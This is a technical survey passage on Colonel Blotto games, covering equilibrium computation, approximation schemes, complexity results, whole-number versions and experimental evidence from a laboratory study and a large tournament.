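In the example with five equilibria, W prefers γ = 0.160 and S prefers γ = 6.236. Suppose each player uses its strategy from the equilibrium it prefers. Both then spend two thirds of their budgets attacking the other's favourites and leave their own poorly defended. W wins each of its favourites with probability 0.363 and each of S's favourites with probability 0.637, so its payoff is

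0.81 × 0.363 + 0.09 × 0.637 + 0.05 = 0.40.

S also gets 0.40. This is less than either player gets in any of the five equilibria, including the one it likes least.

Suppose each player uses its strategy from the equilibrium it likes least. Both then spend 97% of their budgets on their own favourites, and each gets 0.86. This is more than either gets at γ = 1, but these strategies are not an equilibrium, because each player could do better by moving resources to the agreed battlefields.

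A cautious player can ignore γ and bid uniformly between 0 and 2w_i on each battlefield, where w_i is its own value for that battlefield. A rival's bid of x_i then reduces the player's payoff by at most x_i/2 on average, by the same bound as for common values. With equal budgets, the player therefore keeps at least 1/2 whatever the rival does, and it can couple these bids as long as it values no battlefield at more than 1/2. No strategy guarantees more, because a rival seeking only to minimize the player's payoff could bid according to the player's values and hold it to 1/2.

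If W and S both play this way, each gets 0.82, the same as at γ = 1. But if W expects S to be this cautious, it could bid just enough to be certain of winning its own favourites and the agreed battlefields, which takes 0.38 of its budget, and spend the rest on S's favourites. That would raise W's payoff to 0.94.

Vu and colleagues offer a simpler way to play when there are many battlefields. A player draws its bids independently from the Lotto marginals for some solution γ, then scales them to add up to the budget. If both players use the same γ and the battlefield values stay within fixed bounds, the most either player could gain by deviating becomes negligible as the number of battlefields grows. Vu and colleagues also prove that the strategy comes close to the best payoff a player can guarantee against any opponent, but only when the players agree on the values.

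## Computing equilibria when the Lotto marginals cannot be used

If the players agree on values but one battlefield is worth more than b/2, the weak player cannot couple its Lotto marginals within its budget. The equilibria of such games vary a lot. In Roberson's solutions for small budgets, for example, the strong player's marginals have an atom at b, or both players choose from a short list of bids. For three or more battlefields of different value, no known formula gives the marginals in general, so an algorithm has to find the marginals and a coupling at the same time.

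### Why a fine grid can fail

One remedy is to allow only bids that are multiples of some small amount and solve the resulting whole-number game, for which efficient algorithms exist. However, Bichler and Ghosh give an example where the error doesn't vanish as that amount shrinks.

Suppose two battlefields are worth 1/2 each, b = 2/3, and the grid divides the strong player's budget into 30 units, so the weak player has 20. In one exact equilibrium of the grid game, the weak player bids (0, 20), (10, 10) or (20, 0) with equal probability, and the strong player uses the four allocations in the table. The last three columns show what the weak player earns from three possible replies.

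| Strong player's allocation | Probability | Reply (9, 11) | Reply (10, 10) | Reply (9.5, 10.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 21) | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (11, 19) | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (20, 10) | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| (21, 9) | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Average | | 1/3 | 1/3 | 5/12 |

The weak player can earn at most 1/3 of the total value with a reply in whole units, but a reply that uses half units earns 5/12, a gain of 1/12.

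The weak player wants to beat a bid of 9 on the first battlefield and a bid of 10 on the second. With continuous bids, this would take slightly more than 19 of its 20 units. On the grid, each winning bid must be a full unit higher, so the weak player would need 10 + 11 = 21. With 20, it can at best win one battlefield and tie the other.

A finer grid does not help. If the budgets are 3q and 2q units, the same equilibrium exists with bids of q − 1 and q in place of 9 and 10. Beating both bids takes just over 2q − 1 units in the original game but 2q + 1 on the grid. The gain from leaving the grid is still 1/12.

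Other equilibria of the grid game can work in the original game. With 30 units, the strong player could choose (5, 25), (15, 15) or (25, 5) with equal probability, which holds the weak player to 1/3 even if the weak player can bid fractions of a unit. But an algorithm that looks for any exact equilibrium of the grid game may return the bad one. Bichler and Ghosh note that picking or repairing a grid equilibrium so that it works in the original game would need a separate proof.

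### One problem for each player

Let U_W be the most the weak player can earn against the strong player's strategy, and U_S the most the strong player can earn against the weak player's strategy. Since the payoffs always sum to 1, the amounts that the two players could gain by deviating sum to

U_W + U_S − 1.

In the grid example, this is 5/12 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/12. An algorithm can therefore look for the two strategies separately, one that minimizes U_W and one that minimizes U_S. The result is close to an equilibrium only if the smallest achievable values of U_W and U_S sum to 1. This condition is the minimax equality, whose standard proofs do not apply directly because payoffs jump at ties.

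For b below 1, Bichler and Ghosh prove the equality in two steps. They first show that the strong player loses nothing by avoiding atoms. It can take any allocation, put a tiny amount on each battlefield where it bid zero, and shift its other bids up or down by small random amounts that leave the total unchanged. As these changes shrink to nothing, each battlefield falls into one of three cases:

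- If one player's bid was higher, that player still wins.
- If the players tied at a positive bid, the strong player now wins half of the time, which is worth as much as the tie.
- If both players bid zero, the strong player now wins.

A strong player with its whole budget on one battlefield can also spare a little, since it has more than b there.

Against a strategy without atoms, ties have probability zero, so the weak player's payoff varies continuously with its bids. The Kneser–Fan minimax theorem requires continuity for only one player, and it gives the equality of the maximin and minimax values.

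Earlier authors relied on general existence theorems. Boix-Adserà and colleagues cite Dasgupta and Maskin, and Perchet and colleagues cite Reny. Bichler and Ghosh give an example of how the theorems' conditions can fail. Suppose two battlefields are worth 1/2 each and b = 1/3. If the strong player bids (1/3, 2/3) and the weak player bids (1/3, 0), the weak player earns 1/4 from the tie. But if the strong player moves any amount below 1/3, however small, from the second battlefield to the first, both of its bids exceed 1/3 and the weak player earns nothing whatever it bids.

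As that amount shrinks to zero, the payoffs stay at 1 for the strong player and 0 for the weak player. Reny's theorem would require one of them to have a strategy that guarantees more than this, even if the rival's strategy varies slightly. Neither has one, because the strong player cannot earn more than 1 and the weak player cannot guarantee more than 0. Dasgupta and Maskin's conditions also fail in this example.

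This game has an equilibrium because the strong player can bid (1/2, 1/2) and win both battlefields. But the earlier game with five equal battlefields and b = 0.3 has no exact equilibrium when players split ties, so no theorem can guarantee one for all budgets under that rule.

### A finite game that includes every deviation

Bichler and Ghosh's approximation scheme also reduces the game to finitely many bids, but it gives the player and the opponent different sets of bids. Take the strong player's strategy first. If it uses only finitely many bids on each battlefield, the weak player's exact bid doesn't matter, only which of those bids it beats or ties. The weak player can choose a level t_i on each battlefield, either zero or one of the strong player's bids, and either match it or bid slightly more. It can afford such a combination if

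Σ t_i ≤ b, with Σ t_i < b if it bids slightly more anywhere.

One allocation for each combination of wins that the budget allows is enough to represent every possible deviation. In the grid example, beating both 9 and 10 is one such combination because their sum, 19, is less than the budget of 20.

The next step is to find a finite set of bids that is good enough for the strong player. The construction takes any nearly optimal strategy, which the algorithm does not need to know, and rounds each bid down to a quantile of its marginal distribution. For example, if the bids on one battlefield are uniform between 0 and 0.8 and there are four levels, bids in the lowest quarter become 0, and the others become 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. Every allocation stays within the budget because no bid goes up.

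Rounding creates atoms that the weak player can exploit to a limited extent. After rounding, a bid slightly above 0.2 wins half of the time instead of a quarter. With K levels, the chance of winning any battlefield rises by at most 1/K, and so does the weak player's total payoff, so on the order of 1/ε levels are enough. Rounding to the nearest multiple of a small amount would not guarantee this bound, because many bids could round to the same level.

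The rounded bids still depend on the unknown strategy and may be irrational. Bichler and Ghosh show that fractions can replace them without changing the weak player's best payoff, provided that two things stay the same:

- the order of the strong player's bids on each battlefield, including any that are equal;
- whether each sum of bids, with one bid from every battlefield, is below, equal to or above each player's budget.

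These requirements are linear equations and inequalities with coefficients of 0, 1 and −1. If the system has a solution, it also has one in fractions whose denominators are below a known bound. A list of all fractions with denominators below that bound therefore contains every bid used by at least one nearly optimal strategy. The list is far too long to write out, but the number of steps in the algorithm depends on the logarithm of the list's length.

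### Learning strategies within the budget

The algorithm solves this finite game with multiplicative weights, a standard learning method. It gives each option a weight, which determines the option's probability, and after every round it multiplies the weights by factors that favour the options that did well. With N options, T rounds and a step size of η, the average result falls short of the best single option by at most an amount on the order of

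(log N)/(ηT) + η.

If η is proportional to ε, on the order of (log N)/ε² rounds reduce this shortfall to order ε.

There are too many allocations to give each one a weight, so the algorithm gives weights to the bids on each battlefield. These weights form marginals for both players, but nothing keeps such marginals within a budget. The algorithm therefore also selects one complete allocation for each player in every round, and penalises marginals that drift away from the selected allocations. Each round has three parts:

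1. For each player, select an allocation that fits the budget and makes that player's current penalty nearly as small as possible.
2. Adjust the strong player's marginals to lower the sum of the weak player's payoff and the strong player's penalty. Adjust the weak player's marginals to raise its payoff minus its own penalty.
3. Put more weight in each penalty on the bid levels where that player's marginals and selected allocation differ most.

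The penalty compares cumulative probabilities. For example, if a marginal gives a 70% chance of a bid of 0.2 or less, the bid on that battlefield in the selected allocations should be 0.2 or less in about 70% of the rounds.

At the end, the algorithm discards the marginals. The strong player picks a round uniformly at random and plays the allocation selected for it in that round, so it always stays within its budget. The penalties ensure that this strategy's marginals are close to the average of the marginals from all rounds. Small differences in cumulative probabilities change payoffs only slightly, so the strategy is also nearly optimal. A second run with the roles reversed gives the weak player's strategy.

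Selecting an allocation is a version of the knapsack problem, in which a traveller packs the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. Here, the items are possible bids. Each bid's value is a score measuring how much it reduces the penalty, and its weight is the size of the bid. The algorithm uses dynamic programming, which builds a solution from solutions to smaller problems. It combines battlefields step by step, rounds the total scores, and keeps only the combination with the smallest total bid for each rounded score. If bids of (0.10, 0.25) and (0.20, 0.12) on two battlefields have the same rounded score, it keeps the second pair because those bids total 0.32 instead of 0.35.

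The algorithm never rounds the costs, so it enforces the budget exactly. For the opponent's replies, it also records whether a combination includes a bid slightly above one of the player's bids, since such a combination must leave part of the budget free.

### Simplifying the game first

Bichler and Ghosh shorten the computation by merging small battlefields. If there are many battlefields worth less than about ε/10, they replace them with on the order of 1/ε equal battlefields that have the same total value. After computing a strategy for the smaller game, they have to convert its bids into bids on the original battlefields.

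Suppose two battlefields of equal value have replaced five small ones, also of equal value, and the player draws bids of 0.02 and 0.06 for the two. Each small battlefield has 2/5 of the value of a replacement, so it could receive 2/5 of a randomly chosen bid, either 0.008 or 0.024. The five small bids would then total 0.08 on average, which is the amount available, but if they were chosen independently they could total as much as 0.12.

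The player can avoid this by assigning the low bid to one half of a circle and the high bid to the other. The player then divides the circle into five equal arcs, one for each small battlefield, and rotates them by a random angle. A battlefield receives 0.024 if its arc lies entirely in the high half and 0.008 otherwise. At most two arcs fit in the high half, so the total never exceeds 0.072. Each battlefield now receives the high bid 30% of the time instead of 50%, but this difference equals the arc's share of the circle, which is tiny when there are many small battlefields.

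The scheme also replaces b with a nearby fraction that takes fewer digits to write. This needs care because the value of the game can jump as b changes, as it does with equal battlefields when b is small. Bichler and Ghosh choose a fraction that lets them adjust one player's bids afterwards so that any new winning combinations within the opponent's budget raise its payoff by at most a small amount.

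### The guarantee and its cost

For every common-value game in which b and the battlefield values are fractions, and for every fraction ε between 0 and 1, the scheme computes an ε-equilibrium. Apart from logarithmic factors, it takes on the order of

n + m²/ε⁵ operations, where m is the smaller of n and 1/ε.

This count treats each operation on exact numbers as one step. A separate bound for ordinary computers is also polynomial in the length of the input and 1/ε, which makes the method a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme. Once the strategies are computed, drawing an allocation takes on the order of n + log(1/ε) operations.

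For a fixed ε, the running time grows almost in proportion to the number of battlefields, but it rises steeply as ε shrinks. When n is larger than 1/ε, the second term is ε⁻⁷, so halving ε multiplies it by 128. With the constants in Bichler and Ghosh's proof, ε = 0.01 would require more than 10¹⁸ rounds of learning. The scheme shows that efficient computation is possible in theory, but it is not practical at that accuracy without much smaller constants. When no battlefield is worth more than b/2, the exact sampler avoids this long computation.

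Bichler and Ghosh used ChatGPT to help improve the running-time bounds and to write formal proofs of the equilibrium guarantees in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

### Many battlefields of similar value

The method of Vu and colleagues from the last section, which scales independent Lotto bids to fit the budget, is much simpler. Its error bound assumes that both players' values for every battlefield, before dividing by the total, lie between two fixed positive limits. A player can then gain at most a share ε of its total value by deviating, where ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors. To reach a given ε, it is enough to have

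n ≥ C · ε⁻² · max(1, ln(1/ε)),

where C depends on the budgets and the two limits. Making ε ten times smaller therefore requires more than a hundred times as many battlefields.

The method works because a sum of many independent bids is usually close to its average, so the scaling changes each bid only a little. Suppose all battlefields have the same value and b = 0.5. With 100 battlefields, the standard deviation of the total is about 6% of the budget for the strong player and 13% for the weak player. With 10,000 battlefields, these figures fall to 0.6% and 1.3%. The weak player's total varies more because many of its bids are zero. The error bound grows as the budgets or the battlefield values become more unequal.

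The assumption about values excludes the hard cases of this section's problem. If the limits on battlefield values stay fixed while the number of battlefields grows, each battlefield's share of the total value shrinks, and eventually none is worth more than b/2. With common values, the exact sampler then works too. If one battlefield keeps a fixed share of the total value as the number of battlefields grows, the ratio between the limits must also grow, and the error bound no longer guarantees anything.

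Vu and colleagues' method is still easier to program, and it also applies to contests where the higher bidder does not always win. For example, a player who bids x against y might win with probability x^R/(x^R + y^R). The same strategies are close to an equilibrium if there are many battlefields and R is large, since a large R means that the higher bidder nearly always wins.

### More than two players

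Boix-Adserà and colleagues study a game with k players who each have a budget of 1 and agree on the battlefields' values. The highest bidder on each battlefield wins it, and players who tie for the highest bid split its value equally.

A bid now has to beat k − 1 rivals. If each rival bids x or less on battlefield i with probability F_i(x), and the rivals choose independently, a bid of x beats all of them with probability F_i(x)^(k−1). This probability should rise in a straight line, as it did with two players, so the marginals satisfy

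F_i(x)^(k−1) = x/(k·v_i) for x between 0 and k·v_i.

A bid of x on battlefield i then earns at most v_i · x/(k·v_i) = x/k, so a whole allocation earns at most 1/k. Each player earns 1/k when all use the same strategy, so any coupling of these marginals that always meets the budget gives an equilibrium. With two players, they are the Lotto marginals for equal budgets. With three players and three equal battlefields, bids range from 0 to 1, but half are below 1/4.

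Boix-Adserà and colleagues construct couplings in two cases, and drawing an allocation takes on the order of n operations in both. The first case allows any number of players but requires that the battlefields can be split into k groups of equal total value. Each player draws k shares of its budget from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random shares that sum to 1. The player then assigns one share to each group and divides it among the group's battlefields in proportion to their values.

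The second case has three players and requires that no battlefield be worth more than 1/3. If there are three equal battlefields, each player chooses a random point on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 and bids the squares of its three coordinates, which always sum to 1. Each coordinate is uniform between −1 and 1, by the same result of Archimedes that underlies Borel's hemisphere. Its square is therefore at most x with probability √x, which is the required marginal.

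With more battlefields, the player places the sphere in n-dimensional space and tilts it so that coordinate i ranges from −√(3v_i) to √(3v_i). The squared coordinates still sum to 1 and have the right marginals. No coordinate on this sphere can exceed 1, so the construction requires every v_i to be at most 1/3.

These strategies offer less protection than an equilibrium strategy does in the two-player game. Suppose one of three players uses the sphere on three equal battlefields. If one rival bids 1 on the first battlefield and the other bids 1/2 on each of the remaining two, the player's payoff falls from 1/3 to about 0.195. Neither rival could gain by deviating alone, but by deviating together they can take value from the player.

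Boix-Adserà and colleagues also solve a "Boolean" version, in which players have equal budgets and bid either 0 or 1 on each battlefield. Their solution works for any number of players and any battlefield values, provided all players share them. They know of no efficient way to sample the exact equilibrium, but they give a fast method for approximating it.

### When equilibria are hard to find

Two papers from autumn 2026 show that finding an equilibrium can be much harder when several players value battlefields differently. Both study games with whole-number resources and use PPAD, a complexity class of search problems that always have a solution. Finding an approximate equilibrium of an arbitrary two-player game is one of the hardest problems in this class. A polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-hard problem would lead to one for every problem in PPAD, but nobody has found such an algorithm.

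*The Complexity of Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Games with Player-Specific Values* (Bichler and Ghosh, September 2026) proves that finding an ε-equilibrium with ε = c/k is PPAD-hard, where k is the number of players and c is some positive constant, even if each player has only three units of resource. Such a player has relatively few possible allocations, so the difficulty comes from the interaction between players. The proof represents the variables of a logical circuit as players and uses additional players and battlefields to imitate its gates, so the number of players grows with the circuit.

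In October 2026, Pollatos and Kontogiannis proved in *The Complexity of Computing Nash Equilibria in Colonel Blotto Games* that five players are enough, although their result requires ε to shrink as the game grows. They represent the actions of an arbitrary two-player game as allocations by two Blotto players. The other three players give those two an incentive to choose only allocations that represent actions.

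The results depend on how the players split ties:

| Players | Units per player | Values | Ties for the highest bid | Finding an equilibrium | Proved in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing number | 3 | Player-specific | Equal split | PPAD-hard | September |
| Any number | 1 | Player-specific | Equal split | Polynomial time | Earlier work on congestion games |
| Growing number | 1 | Common | Some players favoured | PPAD-hard | September |
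| 5 | Any number | Player-specific | Equal split | PPAD-hard | October |
| Any number | Any number | Player-specific | Each tied player gets the full value | Polynomial time | October |

None of the hardness proofs covers common values with equally split ties. For divisible resources, Bichler and Ghosh leave open whether a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme exists even for three players with common values.

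Two-player games can also be PPAD-hard to solve if a battlefield can be won partially. Pollatos and Kontogiannis prove this even with only two battlefields, when each player's payoff can take up to four levels as that player's bid rises. In these games, a higher bid never hurts the bidder or helps the rival, but the payoffs do not add up to a constant, so an algorithm cannot solve for the two players' strategies separately.

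## Whole-number resources and how people play

When resources come in whole units, each player has a finite number of allocations, so von Neumann's theorem applies and the game has an exact equilibrium even if the players split ties. But ties now happen with positive probability, and a player who wants to outbid a rival has to commit a full extra unit. Whether the budgets are odd or even also matters.

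In this section, the strong player has A units and the weak player has B, so b = B/A. Unless stated otherwise, all battlefields are worth 1/n and players split the value of a tied battlefield. The solutions are for indivisible units and can fail when units are divisible, as the last section showed.

### A small game solved in full

Suppose each player has 6 units for three battlefields, and one bids 0, 2 and 4 in random order. The table shows the average share of a battlefield the rival wins, counting a tie as half.

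| Rival's bid | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share won | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 | 1 | 1 |

Up to a bid of 5, each extra unit adds 1/6 of a battlefield, because it turns a loss to one of the three possible bids into a tie, or a tie into a win. A bid of y therefore wins at most (y + 1)/6 of a battlefield. With 6 units on three battlefields, the rival wins at most (6 + 3)/6 = 1.5 battlefields, or half the total. If both players bid this way, neither can gain by deviating, and the value of the game is 1/2.

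In the first section, a rival exploited the same shuffle, with bids of 0, 1/3 and 2/3 of the budget, by bidding (0.35, 0.35, 0.30). Those bids would be 2.1, 2.1 and 1.8 units here.

Bidding 1 or 3 with equal probability on every battlefield would also hold the rival to 1/2, but three odd bids cannot sum to 6. A player can still use some odd bids. *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* gives an equilibrium strategy for this game in which every bid from 0 to 4 has probability 1/5:

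- (2, 2, 2), the three orders of (3, 3, 0) and the three orders of (4, 1, 1) each have probability 1/10.
- The six orders of (4, 2, 0) each have probability 1/20.

The equilibrium marginals are therefore not unique, although they are when resources are divisible. But no equilibrium strategy includes a bid of 5 or 6. Against the strategy above, raising a bid from 4 to 5 adds only 1/10 of a battlefield, while using that unit to raise a lower bid would add 1/5.

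### Hart's two auxiliary games

Hart solved games of this kind through two simpler ones. In the Colonel Lotto game, each player divides the units into n piles without assigning them to battlefields, and the two players' piles are then matched at random. The random matching is equivalent to shuffling an allocation across the battlefields in Blotto, and Colonel Lotto and Blotto have the same value.

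In the discrete General Lotto game, each player chooses only a probability distribution over whole numbers, with an average of A/n for one player and B/n for the other. As in the continuous version, an equilibrium carries over to Blotto if each player can correlate their bids across battlefields so that every bid follows the chosen distribution and the total stays within budget, but in the discrete game the bids must also be whole numbers.

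Suppose both players have A units and m = A/n is a whole number. Two distributions then solve the General Lotto game:

- the odd one, in which 1, 3, …, 2m − 1 are equally likely;
- the even one, in which 0, 2, …, 2m are equally likely.

Hart proved that a player can produce the odd distribution exactly when A and n are both odd or both even, and the even distribution exactly when A is even. At least one is always possible, because n divides A, so n must be odd whenever A is odd. If the number of battlefields is even, the player can pair them and split 2m units between the two battlefields in each pair. If it is odd, the player also needs a group of three, like the one in the small game.

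Hart found optimal strategies for all games with equal budgets. For unequal budgets on three or more battlefields, the solution covers only budgets that are close together. If the stronger player has A units and there are n battlefields, the weaker player must have more units than the largest multiple of n that does not exceed A. With five battlefields and A = 14, that means 11, 12 or 13 units. If A is a multiple of n, the solution covers no unequal budgets.

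### Budgets that are further apart

Marcin Dziubiński's *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game* (November 2025) extended the solution to many of the remaining budgets. In the simplest case, n divides A and both are odd or both are even. The strong player uses the odd distribution, and the value is b/2 as long as B is at least 2A/n − 2. With five battlefields and 15 units, for example, the strong player bids 1, 3 and 5 equally often on each battlefield.

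With 14 units, it cannot bid an odd number on all five battlefields, because five odd numbers never sum to 14. If the weak player has 4 units, these strategies form an equilibrium:

- The strong player bids 2 on a random battlefield and divides the other four into two pairs. On each pair it bids (1, 5), (3, 3) or (5, 1), each with probability 1/3.
- The weak player sends all 4 units to a random battlefield with probability 2/3, and otherwise bids 2 on each of two random battlefields.

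Against the strong player's strategy, a bid of 4 wins unless the strong player bids 5 on that battlefield, so it wins 11/15 of the time. Bids of 2 and 2, or of 3 and 1, also win 11/15 of a battlefield on average, and no other division does better. Against the weak player's strategy, a bid of x by the strong player wins with probability at most 2/3 + x/15. The strong player therefore wins at most 64/15 battlefields on average, and the weak player wins at least 11/15. The value is therefore 11/75, or about 0.147.

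The general formula uses R, the remainder when A is divided by n. If R is not zero and B is an even number between 2(A − R)/n and A − R, the value is

(B/2A) · [1 + R(n − R) / ((A − R)(A + n − R))].

The weak player's value lies on a straight line between the values of B/2A at the multiples of n on either side of A. With five battlefields and B = 6, B/2A is 0.3 at A = 10 and 0.2 at A = 15, so the weak player's value at A = 14 is 0.22. The weak player benefits because the curve of B/2A lies below this line between the two multiples.

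### Why an odd budget costs the weak player something

When n does not divide A, the weak player's only optimal distribution in the General Lotto game uses only even bids, including zero. A Blotto player with an odd budget cannot use this distribution, because at least one bid must be odd on every draw. Dziubiński therefore solves a constrained General Lotto game in which the weak player must bid an odd number with probability at least 1/n. The weak player adds some odd bids to the even distribution. The strong player also mixes odd and even bids, so that each odd bid by the weak player earns slightly less than an even bid would for the same resources.

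The extra constraint lowers the weak player's value by

min(R, n − R) / (2(A − R)(A + n − R)).

The paper's formula mistakenly uses the larger of R and n − R here instead of the smaller. The strategies in the paper give the smaller, and a small game confirms it. Suppose there are three battlefields and the budgets are 4 and 3. The strong player can bid (2, 1, 1) and the weak player (2, 1, 0), each in random order. Checking every possible reply shows neither player can gain by deviating. The weak player's value is 7/18, or 0.389, but the printed formula gives 0.361.

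The mistake also affects the paper's conclusion that an odd budget can leave the weak player with less than b/2. With the corrected formula, this never happens in the range the formula covers.

The table compares whole and divisible units for five battlefields and A = 14.

| Weak player's units | Value, whole units | Value, divisible units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0 |
| 3 | no formula | 0.040 |
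| 4 | 0.147 | 0.120 |
| 5 | 0.180 | 0.176 |
| 6 | 0.220 | 0.214 |
| 7 | 0.253 | 0.250 |
| 10 | 0.367 | 0.357 |
| 12 | 0.433 | 0.429 |

A fifth unit adds 0.033 to the weak player's value and a sixth adds 0.040. With 2 units, the weak player still wins something because the strong player cannot bid 2.8 on every battlefield. The strong player has to bid 3 on four battlefields and 2 on the fifth, where the weak player can tie.

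Dziubiński leaves open the games with budgets between those of the last two cases, from ⌊A/n⌋ + 1 to 2⌈A/n⌉ − 3 units. With ten battlefields and A = 100, these are budgets of 11 to 17 units. Six games with three battlefields also remain open, those with budgets of 7 and 5, 13 and 9, 13 and 11, 19 and 13, 19 and 15, and 19 and 17.

The paper's summary lists everything above this gap as solved, but its theorems do not cover unequal budgets when n is odd and A/n is an even whole number, such as 6 units against 4 on three battlefields.

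### Algorithms for whole-number games

A computer can find the equilibrium of any particular whole-number game, including games without a formula and games whose battlefields differ in value, but the number of possible allocations makes this difficult. A player with 120 units and six battlefields can allocate them in 234,531,275 ways.

Dziubiński credits Ahmadinejad and colleagues (2019) with the first algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of units and battlefields. The algorithm is slow in practice because it uses the ellipsoid method to solve a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Its running time grows with the number of units, so a budget of a million units takes far longer than a budget of a thousand, even though the number is only three digits longer.

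Behnezhad and colleagues (2022) made the linear program much smaller by representing a mixed strategy as a flow through a network. The network has a layer for each battlefield, and each point in a layer represents the number of units the player has already spent. A link to the next layer is a bid, and a complete route is an allocation. The flow along the links gives the probability of each bid on each battlefield, and the payoffs depend only on these probabilities.

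For 120 units and six battlefields, such a network has 29,766 links. The number of links grows roughly in proportion to nA². Dziubiński gives the program's size as A²/n, which is too small for a network in which every allocation has its own route.

Beaglehole and colleagues (2023) use multiplicative weights, the learning method described in the last section, and draw allocations quickly without listing them all. The number of rounds depends on the logarithm of the number of allocations and on the accuracy required. The result is an ε-equilibrium, which Dziubiński notes may be far from any exact equilibrium. Such results approximate the value well, but a researcher would have to solve a great many games this way to notice that odd and even budgets differ.

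### Unequal budgets in the laboratory

*An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games* reports a direct test of Roberson's solution. In 2008, Chowdhury, Kovenock and Sheremeta had 128 students at Purdue University divide tokens among eight boxes of equal value. The strong player had 200 tokens and the weak player 120, so the budget ratio b was 0.6. The strong player won ties, but this rule matters little because players could bid in steps as small as half a token.

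Each student kept the same role and played 15 rounds in which the higher bid won each box. Half of the students met a randomly chosen opponent in every round, and the other half always met the same one. (They also played 15 rounds in which a lottery decided each box.)

For these budgets, Roberson's solution predicts uniform bids between 0 and 50, except that the weak player should bid zero on each box 40% of the time, which averages 3.2 of the eight boxes. The strong player should win 70% of the boxes.

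The strong players won 71%, which does not differ significantly from the prediction. The weak players often abandoned some boxes, while the strong players usually covered all of them. The paper plots how often weak players bid zero but gives no percentage to compare with the predicted 40%. Only 0.5% of all bids exceeded 50, a limit nobody had told the players about.

Predictions of how bids were distributed within the range were less accurate. Players chose very low and moderately high bids more often than predicted. The standard deviation of the strong players' bids ranged from 10.8 to 12.5 tokens across the boxes, compared with 14.4 for a uniform distribution. For the weak players it ranged from 14.0 to 15.8, compared with a predicted 16.6. Strong players also bid more on the first boxes than on the last ones, averaging 26.2 tokens on box 1 and 22.3 on box 8.

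Players departed most from the theory by repeating their bids across rounds. If they had randomised independently in every round, they would rarely have made the same bid on the same box twice in a row. The table shows how often they actually did so.

| Opponent | Strong player repeats a bid | Weak player repeats a bid |
|---|---|---|
| New in each round | 52% | 36% |
| Always the same | 18% | 24% |

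When opponents changed, players also tended to bid more on a box they had just won, even after accounting for their previous bid there. This effect disappeared when the opponent stayed the same.

Repeating a bid carries little risk against a new opponent who has not seen the earlier rounds, but it is risky against the same opponent. Against a fixed opponent, players who changed their bids more from round to round won more boxes, up to a point. The students therefore became less predictable in that setting, but not completely unpredictable. Strong players' bids were still correlated from one round to the next, while weak players' bids were almost uncorrelated.

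The rounds decided by lottery show that the students responded to the rules. When a player's chance of winning a box equals its share of the tokens there, the equilibrium is to divide the budget equally, without randomising. Bids were much closer together in these rounds, and over 40% of the strong players' bids were exactly 25.

### A tournament with thousands of players

Arad and Rubinstein, in *Multi-Dimensional Iterative Reasoning in Action*, studied how people play the game for the first time. They collected allocations from 6,533 people, including 4,605 students in game theory courses in 25 countries and 1,928 readers of an Israeli business newspaper. Each participant divided 120 troops among six battlefields once, and the organisers matched it against the allocations of the other participants in the same tournament. A tie counted as a loss for both sides. The organisers named the top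 three players but gave no other prize.

The table groups the allocations by the number of battlefields that received more than 20 troops, the number each would receive in an equal split. The score is the average number of battlefields won against an opponent.

| Battlefields with more than 20 troops | Students | Score | Newspaper readers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 2.24 | 11% | 2.04 |
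| 1 | 12% | 1.73 | 7% | 1.73 |
| 2 | 19% | 2.59 | 13% | 2.54 |
| 3 | 22% | 2.95 | 22% | 2.89 |
| 4 | 26% | 3.08 | 33% | 3.05 |
| 5 | 8% | 3.15 | 14% | 2.92 |

Arad and Rubinstein argue that people decide on one feature of an allocation at a time rather than comparing whole allocations. A player might start from the equal split, see that 24 troops on each of five battlefields would beat it, and then see that 30 on each of four would beat that. The response times fit this account. Students who chose the equal split took a median of 113 seconds, compared with 182 for those who strengthened five battlefields and 192 for those who strengthened four.

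Players also treated the last digit as a separate choice. More than half of all bids were multiples of 10, and many of the others were 1 or 21, just enough to beat a bid of 0 or 20. Battlefields in the middle received more troops than those at the edges. Students abandoned the sixth battlefield 22% of the time but the third and fourth only 11% of the time.

### The equilibria of the tournament game

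Because a tie is a loss for both sides, this game is not constant-sum, and Arad and Rubinstein knew of no analysis of its equilibria. *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game*, by Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski (2024), provided one. In the simplest equilibrium, a player groups the battlefields into three pairs, draws a whole number x from 0 to 40, and bids x and 40 − x on every pair. Each bid from 0 to 40 then has probability 1/41. A rival's bid of y in this range wins with probability y/41, so every allocation without a bid above 40 wins an average of 120/41, or 2.93, battlefields. The equilibrium holds despite the tie rule because every bid in the range is equally likely to tie.

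There are many other equilibria. Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski prove that every allocation with at most 40 troops on each battlefield appears in at least one of them. That is about 64 million allocations, or 27% of the total.

The proof starts from a strategy that divides 40 troops within each pair, independently of the other pairs. This strategy sometimes uses the following two allocations:

- (40, 0, 25, 15, 10, 30)
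- (5, 35, 30, 10, 40, 0)

If the player swaps their bids on the second, fourth and sixth battlefields, they become

- (40, 35, 25, 10, 10, 0)
- (5, 0, 30, 15, 40, 30).

Both allocations still sum to 120, and each battlefield still receives the same two bids, so the marginals do not change. The new strategy is therefore also an equilibrium strategy, and a similar swap can introduce any other allocation with no bid above 40.

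The equilibria can also have different payoffs. If one player's bids are uniform over the odd numbers up to 39 and the other's are uniform over the even numbers up to 40, they never tie and each wins three battlefields on average.

With so many equilibria, it is hard to tell from a single allocation whether a player is following one. Even the equal split belongs to some equilibria. Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski do not determine whether any equilibrium includes an allocation such as (60, 30, 30, 0, 0, 0), which uses three battlefields but puts more than 40 troops on one of them. No equilibrium includes an allocation that uses only one or two battlefields, because a player can always secure 2.93 battlefields on average. Yet sending all 120 troops to one battlefield was the fourth most popular choice in the tournament.

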